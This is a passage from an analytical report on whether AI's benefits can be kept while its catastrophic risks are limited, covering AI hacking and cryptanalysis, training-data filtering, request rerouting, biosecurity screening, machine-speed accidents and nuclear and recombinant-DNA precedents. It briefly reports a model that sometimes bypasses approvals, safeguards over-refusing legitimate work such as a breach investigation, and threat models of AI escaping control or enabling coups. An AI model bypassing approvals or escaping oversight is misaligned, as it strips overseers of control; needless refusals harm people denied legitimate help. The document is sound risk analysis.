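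The word "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt, since AI companies train their models heavily on programming, which includes finding errors. Outsiders disagree about how large the advance was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in exploiting known flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

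Z.ai's notes on its next model, *GLM-5.3*, describe the model's hacking ability as emergent and as developing faster than expected. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks. Its score on one test of exploiting flaws rose from 24 to 54, while its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose only from 55 to 63. Abilities may rise together by default, but a developer can push one much faster than the rest.

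### Mathematics and encryption

The gains and the dangers may be hardest to tell apart in mathematics. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws are mathematical, the remedy is to switch to algorithms built on different mathematics. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public.

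Encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the result. A mathematician who found one would have made a great discovery in number theory and broken some widely used encryption. The discovery and the attack would be the same piece of mathematics. (This is only an illustration, not a description of what the companies found.)

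AI models were proving famous conjectures and helping to find cryptographic weaknesses in the same months. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how Mythos Preview helped find better attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

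Coding, mathematics and hacking may have improved together because a computer can often check the answers. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys. He sees the same quality in many recent mathematical results. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on a type of software flaw that a program can reliably confirm. When checking is fast and automatic, developers can train a model on far more attempts than they could in medicine, where checking an answer may take years. If this is the main reason, the dangers from hacking will tend to come before most of the medical gains.

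Loss of control also needs general ability, because a system that can't plan ahead or work for long by itself is unlikely to evade people who want to switch it off. Biological weapons fit the argument less well, because much of the danger comes from specialised knowledge, and narrow biological models may supply some of that knowledge.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The weakest of the four premises is that nobody can remove AI's dangerous capabilities without losing the useful ones. Developers have already separated the two to some extent, for example by keeping certain material out of the training data.

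*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters information related to biological threats out of a model's training data. Software first searches the training documents for words on a blocklist. A classifier, a smaller AI model, can then review the documents that contain those words, so that a harmless biology article isn't removed because of one suspicious term. The aim is a model that knows much less about biological threats than an unfiltered one but about as much about everything else. The paper concludes that filtering gives open-weight models, which anyone can download, safeguards that resist tampering.

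Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and parts of words from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level in medicine. Filtering this way also did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, they would offset the 7,000-fold increase in about eight years.

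Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. People who have a model's weights can also try to restore what filtering left out by training the model further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much training this takes for narrow biological models.

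Rathi and Radford's results are good evidence that a developer can remove a whole field of knowledge from a model. But the field they removed is the one many people hope to benefit from most. A model that knew nothing about dangerous viruses would be safer but of little use to someone developing a vaccine against them.

Filtering training data is better suited to removing knowledge than skill. Instructions for making a toxin are in particular documents, which a developer can leave out. If Carlini and colleagues are right that the ability to hack comes from being good with code, removing that ability might also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers. Similarly, a developer might have to leave out much of mathematics to prevent a model from breaking ciphers. A model that reasons well may also be able to work out the facts a developer left out, or use them if someone supplies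 them.

### Blocking and rerouting requests

A developer can also keep the ability in the model and control who uses it. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions: Fable 5 for the public, with stricter safeguards, and Mythos 5 for vetted users. When a classifier detects that a request to Fable 5 is about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

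The separation restricts a few fields much more than others. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic rerouted most biology requests to a weaker model. In August it reduced this rerouting by about 85 percent, mainly for everyday health questions and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

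Harmless and dangerous requests in biology can look almost identical. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Screening is even harder because dangerous requests are rare. If one biology request in 100,000 came from someone planning an attack, a classifier that blocked every such request and only 1 percent of the others would still block about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

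Anthropic's solution is to judge the user as well as the request. It now gives some life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, through a programme developed with the US government. In cybersecurity, it lets the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not to develop attacks. This limit is sensible because defenders need to find flaws more than they need finished attacks, although finding a flaw is also part of an attacker's work.

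These safeguards can do harm by missing dangerous requests or by blocking legitimate ones. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access began to return only at the end of the month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the improved classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that American models refused to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

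### Giving defenders a head start

Another option is to let defenders use a dangerous ability before attackers can get it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. OpenAI has since done something similar with its Astra model, at first giving only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

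Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Schneier criticised how few flaws had been fixed and how little detail Anthropic released. The number of fixes was low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

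How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly others catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. Earlier that year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the gap stays at six to seven months, open models should match Mythos Preview's hacking ability around the end of 2026.

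Anthropic expected the flaws already found in open-source software to include nearly 3,900 serious ones. Suppose maintainers had fixed the first 75 in a single month. By this report's calculation, fixing all of them at that pace would take more than four years, and maintainers would have to work eight times as fast to finish within six and a half months. Fixes also have to reach users, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

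Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is right that no company can keep an ability from the public for long by restricting only its own model. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to improve its safeguards, and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights after release. But Uren goes too far in arguing that progress in open models has overtaken the debate about restricting Mythos, because a delay of half a year is enough time to repair the most important systems.

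The cryptographic weaknesses give defenders a harder deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about them, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. So two of the best-informed companies may take about as long to switch as open models take to catch up in hacking, and most other organisations will probably take longer.

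### What partial separation is worth

Like other restrictions on use, rerouting and vetted access do little to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, because the developer still runs the complete model internally. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 behaved better in tests than its predecessor but could still sometimes bypass approvals. Leaving knowledge out of training might make an uncontrolled system less dangerous, but it would not remove the planning and persistence that make the system hard to control.

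The earlier example gives a rough idea of what such a partial solution is worth. Suppose that misuse makes up half of general AI's 1 percent yearly risk, and that safeguards remove all of it at the cost of a tenth of the growth. Society can then have 9 percent growth at a yearly risk of 0.5 percent. (The numbers are again invented, and they assume that open models don't undo the safeguards.)

With the safeguards, the cautious society uses AI for all ten years instead of 4.5 and becomes about 2.5 times as rich, but its total risk rises slightly, from 4.4 to 4.9 percent. The safeguards cut the risk for the society with log utility from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, but leave it about 10 percent poorer than it would have been without them.

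## Catastrophic risks that remain in narrow and tool systems

Most of the earlier examples assumed that narrow AI carries a tenth of general AI's risk. Nobody has measured the real fraction, and the case for separating the benefits from the risks depends heavily on it. If narrow AI delivered 4 percent growth but carried more than two fifths of general AI's risk, society would have no reason to prefer it.

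Aguirre wants tools instead of AGI, but in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he lists risks he expects even from the systems he would permit. These systems could give almost anyone the abilities of a loyal team of experts, including experts in chemical weapons. They could impersonate people, which would help fraudsters and damage public debate. Automation could lower wages, and machines could take over decisions they shouldn't make, such as those in court. Companies could use AI to manipulate people and capture their attention.

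His answer to whether people can manage such systems is "a clear...maybe". He thinks people probably can, with enough cooperation, as long as the systems stay about as capable as the best ones of early 2025. The general models of late 2026 are far more capable than that.

### Designing poisons and viruses

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, has a program that proposes molecules for new drugs and penalises those likely to be toxic. In an exercise for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's researchers made the program reward toxicity instead. According to the 2022 article about the exercise, reproduced in Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the program took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules with even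 higher predicted toxicity.

The program could only design molecules, so narrowness alone doesn't prevent misuse. But *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that nobody made or tested the new molecules. A shortage of known poisons also never held back chemical attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and a known nerve agent, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people. Chemical weapons don't reproduce, so the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and spread. A longer list of poisons could contribute to a massacre, but probably not to a catastrophe in the sense used here.

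A virus that spreads between people is more dangerous, because even a small release could reach the whole world. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to design complete viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. Their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. The researchers built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A mixture containing these viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus, while a mixture of natural viruses did not. This could eventually help treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics.

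AI is still a long way from inventing viruses at will. King and colleagues used a very well-studied virus with only 11 genes as their template, and designs that differed more from known viruses failed more often. Kaelber (2026) concludes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI can't invent a new virus from scratch, but thinks it already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways.

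The developers of Evo left viruses that infect plants, animals and people out of its training data. King and colleagues report that this kept the base Evo 2 model from designing such viruses. But Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that these precautions were largely voluntary. Other researchers have already trained the open model further for new tasks. Nobody knows how much a model can infer about the omitted viruses from related ones in its training data.

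### From a design to a weapon

Turning a design on a computer into a weapon takes materials, equipment and skill, and the result has to work in the real world. An attacker also has to make enough of it and release it without getting caught. Kaelber stresses that AI can't replace the biology supply chain, so suppliers can still stop a dangerous project after the design stage.

AI does make some of these steps cheaper. Kaelber says the best success rate for designing proteins that attach to a target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022, before AI transformed the work, to about half in 2025. A team that needed ten working proteins would have had to test about 10,000 designs in 2022, but only about 20 in 2025. This saves drug companies money, but it also lets a small group attempt more.

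Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to stop a dangerous project, and many check orders for sequences from known threats. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that these checks no longer caught them reliably. They tested more than 75,000 variants on four commercial screening systems, according to heise online, and then helped to repair the software. After the repairs, the systems caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The variants were only computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

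The repairs have held up fairly well. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder test of four repaired tools. Two already exceeded the standard in the US screening framework, and upgrades improved the other two.

The larger gap is that some suppliers may not screen at all. The Belfer Center notes that US rules cover federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier. Hopkins (2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*) sees support from both parties and the industry for a legal screening requirement. Such a law would be especially useful because it would work whether a design came from a narrow program, a general model or a person.

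Kaelber argues that slowing the most advanced models would probably help much less against biological threats than against hacking, because the most important tools for designing biological products are not chatbots. This may become less true, since Claude Mythos 5 has already beaten specialised models at one protein task. But a society that relied on narrow AI for cures would probably build more biological design programs, so limiting general AI for safety could increase the biological danger. Kaelber expects these programs to produce cures before they cause harm, which is a good reason to keep them but doesn't make them safe.

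### Helping a beginner in the laboratory

A biological design program is most useful to someone who already understands biology, whereas a chatbot can explain each step to a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this helps. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

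The AI models made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish them.

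The models' own mistakes explain part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined a step that participants could plan entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who reached that step, 27 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Twelve of the remaining 29 (41 percent) succeeded, so inexperience in the laboratory was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The paper found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

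AI helps beginners much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a beginner, so people who were better at using them could have gained more.

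The need for physical skill remains an obstacle, though researchers disagree about how large it is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that beginners can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Automated laboratories could weaken this obstacle. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into DNA experiments. People still built and supplied the laboratory and dealt with some equipment failures, and Turner notes that its creators did not show that a beginner could use it for dangerous work.

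The trial therefore gives some reassurance about mid-2025 models but very little about those of December 2026. Its participants also had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill millions. Better AI could give the skill to some who have only the wish. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

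The models in these studies were general tools of the kind Aguirre would allow. They only answered questions, while people made every decision and did all the physical work. Keeping AI as a tool therefore barely reduces this danger, but keeping it narrow removes most of it, because a program that works only on proteins can't teach a beginner how to run a laboratory.

### Accidents at machine speed

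On May 6, 2010, a large investor used an automated program to sell about $4 billion worth of contracts tied to American share prices. US regulators later found that the program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The Dow Jones share index lost about 600 points in five minutes. A five-second pause in trading then gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered most of that loss within half an hour.

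Knight Capital's failure in 2012 had a simpler cause. The company installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers, and the old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Automatic emails about an error had gone out before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The programs involved were narrow and not very intelligent. They did damage because they acted faster than people could understand the problem. In the flash crash, they also did damage because they reacted to one another. More capable narrow programs could avoid some errors, but people would also use them for more of the work, including in power grids and hospitals.

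Such accidents are unlikely to become catastrophic by themselves. Exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades, and engineers can usually restart a power grid within days. Mass death would require many essential services to fail together and stay down, which is more likely if they all depend on the same software. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Automatic pauses, separate backups and staff who can run a service by hand would all help, without anyone having to predict which program will fail.

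### Targeting and nuclear warning

In war, a machine's mistake can have irreversible consequences even when a person decides whether to act on it. A 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* described Lavender, a system that officers said had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said checking a name often took about 20 seconds. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 in a little over 200 hours. The Israeli military disputed the account and said it used such software only to help analysts.

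Even when targeting software is a narrow tool and a person approves every target, that approval may be a very weak safeguard. The software can make a war much deadlier for civilians, but it would probably have to contribute to a much larger war to cause mass death across whole countries.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where a narrow tool could contribute to a catastrophe. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

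A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm. Suppose it detects every real attack and raises a false alarm once in ten years, while real attacks come once in 500 years. It then gives about 50 false alarms for every true one. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, five out of six alarms would still be false, but officers might trust the system more because it had so rarely been wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

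In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement counts against giving an AI agent the power to launch missiles, but it doesn't address tools that advise a leader who has only minutes to decide. Aguirre says little about military AI, except that any AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither.

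A tool with no general intelligence could also make nuclear war more likely, even if it worked perfectly. If AI became very good at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, a country might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and prepare to launch them sooner.

### Harms that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

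For example, hospitals can normally cope with a long power cut, but they would find it much harder if fake calls were also flooding the emergency lines, hackers had locked the patient records and people no longer believed official announcements. Narrow systems could produce all of these problems. The problems overlap heavily with Aguirre's list, though he mostly considers the risks one at a time.

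Kasirzadeh is right that a catastrophe doesn't need a single spectacular cause, but it is much less clear that smaller harms would keep accumulating, because societies also adapt. Banks improve their checks after a wave of fraud, and people learn to distrust voices that could be faked. The harms become catastrophic only if, for a long time, they grow faster than societies can adapt, and nobody has good evidence that they will.

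*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. The effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies that employ few people may use their profits to lobby for laws that help them employ even fewer.

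States that live on oil revenue partly support this idea, because their rulers can often ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway, however, was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The argument also depends on AI replacing most human work. A few narrow systems couldn't do that, so keeping AI narrow slows the process, but enough narrow systems to automate the whole economy could produce the same result.

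Obedient tools could also help a small group seize power. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that this check disappears if AI systems loyal to a few leaders can replace the soldiers and officials.

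Surveillance requires even less intelligence from an AI system. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. Face recognition and software that reads messages could let a government watch its citizens as closely with far fewer staff. A dictatorship that nobody could ever end would be an existential catastrophe, even if it was run by people and didn't count as a loss of human control.

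Better control of AI makes this danger worse, because a system that always obeys its owner will also obey an owner who wants to abolish elections. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies reduces misuse by terrorists but gives those companies, or the government above them, more power. Aguirre recognises this conflict and suggests public or non-profit development and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. These ideas might spread the benefits more widely but would do little to stop a government that already controls the army.

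### How much of the danger narrowness removes

Keeping AI narrow helps most in preventing a system from escaping control, since a program that only predicts how proteins fold can't plan an escape. How much narrowness reduces the other dangers varies much more.

| Danger | Could it be catastrophic? | If AI is narrow | If AI is general but only a tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system escapes human control | Yes | Almost gone | Much smaller, unless someone turns the tool into an agent |
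| Experts design a dangerous virus | Yes | Remains | Remains |
| A beginner learns to make a biological weapon | Yes | Mostly gone | Remains |
| Automated systems fail together | Unlikely | Remains | Smaller if people have time to check |
| False nuclear alarms or fear of a first strike | Yes | Remains | Remains |
| People gradually lose influence | Possibly | Smaller | Smaller while people really make the decisions |
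| A small group seizes power | Yes, if permanent | Smaller | Remains |

The earlier assumption that narrow AI carries a tenth of general AI's risk is reasonable if escape from human control makes up nine tenths of that risk, even if narrowness doesn't reduce the other dangers. If escape makes up only half, narrow AI would also have to remove four fifths of the other dangers to reach a tenth. That seems too optimistic, because the dangers from designed viruses and nuclear warning systems would largely remain.

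Suppose instead that escape makes up half the risk and that narrowness removes half of the rest. Narrow AI then carries a quarter of general AI's risk, or 0.25 percent a year. With 4 percent growth from narrow AI, the cautious society in the earlier example would still refuse general AI, but its total risk over ten years would be 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The society with log utility would stop using narrow AI and run general AI for all ten years.

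## Earlier attempts to keep a technology's benefits without its dangers

Other technologies could reduce some of the danger that remains in narrow AI, if they are developed in time. Software that checks DNA orders, for example, makes biological design programs less dangerous without taking them away from drug researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this strategy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

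Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Suppose that a program for designing viruses will arrive in 2028, and factories that can make a vaccine against any new virus within weeks will arrive in 2032. If the yearly risk of a designed pandemic in between is 0.5 percent, the total risk is about 2 percent. Delaying the program by one year and bringing the factories forward by two would cut the total to 0.5 percent, and people would still end up with both. (The numbers are invented.)

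*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink and colleagues, identifies defensive, safety and substitute technologies as worth speeding up. A vaccine is a defence, a reactor's containment building is a safety technology, and a solar panel is a substitute for coal. Sandbrink and colleagues think the strategy can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. In the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), they also consider halting dangerous technologies altogether.

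The strategy requires knowing which technologies are protective, and people disagree about that. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Many people would now delay superintelligence before anything else. Protective technologies also often lack customers, since few people will pay for a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) therefore thinks the main problem is getting a free society's institutions, including its markets, to favour protective technologies.

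### Nuclear energy

Uranium for nuclear power and uranium for nuclear bombs go through most of the same preparation. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. An enrichment plant can supply either, because both require removing uranium-238.

Most of the work comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 4 percent has only 24. By the standard formula, fuel at 4 percent has already had about two thirds of the enrichment work that bomb material needs, and uranium at 20 percent has had about nine tenths. (This is the author's own calculation, assuming that the waste contains 0.25 percent uranium-235.)

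A bomb can also be made from plutonium. Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a weapon. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so chemistry alone can separate them, though the work is dangerous and the material is radioactive.

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, its government looked for a way to keep the benefits of atomic energy without an arms race. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee on the problem, and David Lilienthal led its board of consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, rejected a simple ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, because peaceful and military work were so similar that each country would have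 to trust its rivals' promises. The fear that a rival was cheating would then be a reason to cheat. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and they couldn't look for a process they didn't know about.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report sorted nuclear activities by whether they could physically contribute to a bomb, whatever the operator intended. It proposed giving an international authority a monopoly on mining and enriching uranium, making plutonium and developing explosives. Countries and companies could freely use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains extra isotopes that make it hard to use in a bomb.

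Twelve Manhattan Project scientists explained that denaturing nuclear material was only a partial solution, after many newspaper readers had taken it for a complete one. Their statement appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a plant that could reverse the denaturing and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only months if it already had the plant. Denaturing could give other countries time to respond, but only if they knew that no such plant existed.

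The safe activities also depended on the dangerous ones. For every kilowatt a safe reactor generated, a dangerous reactor would generate about one more while making the safe reactor's fuel. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", so the authority would need to do its own research to keep it in the right place. Nobody tested the plan. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected his version.

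By 1953 the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and President Dwight Eisenhower proposed something less ambitious. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) asked governments to give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin without a worldwide inspection system. The agency became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but its bank of material stayed small, and countries mostly supplied reactors and fuel to one another directly.

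Some of that fuel became a problem for later generations. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) notes that Venezuela's RV-1 research reactor was a product of the Atoms for Peace programme. The reactor shut down in 1991, but 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium stayed there until a joint operation shipped it to the United States in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*.

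The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combines access to nuclear technology with inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

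The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can legally come close to building a bomb and then leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 there might be by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs.

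The bargain is also under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that members failed to agree in May 2026, this time over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, they were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026).

India, which had refused to sign the treaty, showed how weak a promise of peaceful use could be. On May 18, 1974, it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had attached only weak safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

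India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion. The United States had told India in 1970 that it didn't consider any nuclear explosive peaceful. But in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a telegram sent on the day of the test, State Department official Schneider (1974) acknowledged that India read the agreement differently and that its public statements had not been deceptive. The same explosive could be used to dig a harbour or destroy one, so the separation between peaceful and military use depended entirely on India's intentions.

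India's final steps from reactor to explosion were short and hard to detect. According to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*, about 75 scientists and engineers built the device, and the test came 20 months after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised the work. An American satellite had photographed the reactor site in 1966, but in August 1972 US intelligence saw a roughly even chance that India had decided to test. When Canada penalised India by cutting off fuel and equipment, the Soviet Union stepped in as a supplier, according to the National Security Archive.

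Governments have had more success with research reactors, because they could change the fuel. Many older reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, meaning more than 20 percent uranium-235. With low-enriched fuel, a reactor needs more uranium to get the same amount of uranium-235 into the same space, so engineers had to develop denser fuels. For a reactor at Kyoto University, this took a decade and help from the United States, France and South Korea. The new fuel maintains the reactor's performance, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). (NNSA is the US National Nuclear Security Administration.)

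In early 2020, the news agency NucNet reported IAEA figures for 171 research reactors built to use highly enriched fuel. Operators had converted 71 and shut down 28, and the other 72 still used it. By December 2025, conversions and shutdowns had reached 111, including plants making medical isotopes. Countries have also returned more than 6,930 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to its country of origin or otherwise dealt with it.

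The change in medicine has been even more complete. The major producers of molybdenum-99, an isotope used in medical scans, now make it without highly enriched uranium. In December 2021, the US government certified that this supply was enough for American patients, which triggered a ban on exporting highly enriched uranium for isotope production, according to NNSA. Patients still get their scans, and fewer sites hold material that could be stolen for a bomb.

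Converting research reactors to low-enriched uranium protects better against thieves than against governments. A terrorist who stole uranium enriched to just under 20 percent would have no plant to enrich it further, but a country with such a plant would need little more work to make it weapons-grade. Some reactors also cannot convert yet because no approved low-enriched fuel meets their unusual requirements, according to NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*.

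### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to do this with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might spread in people's intestines, and Berg put the experiment off.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

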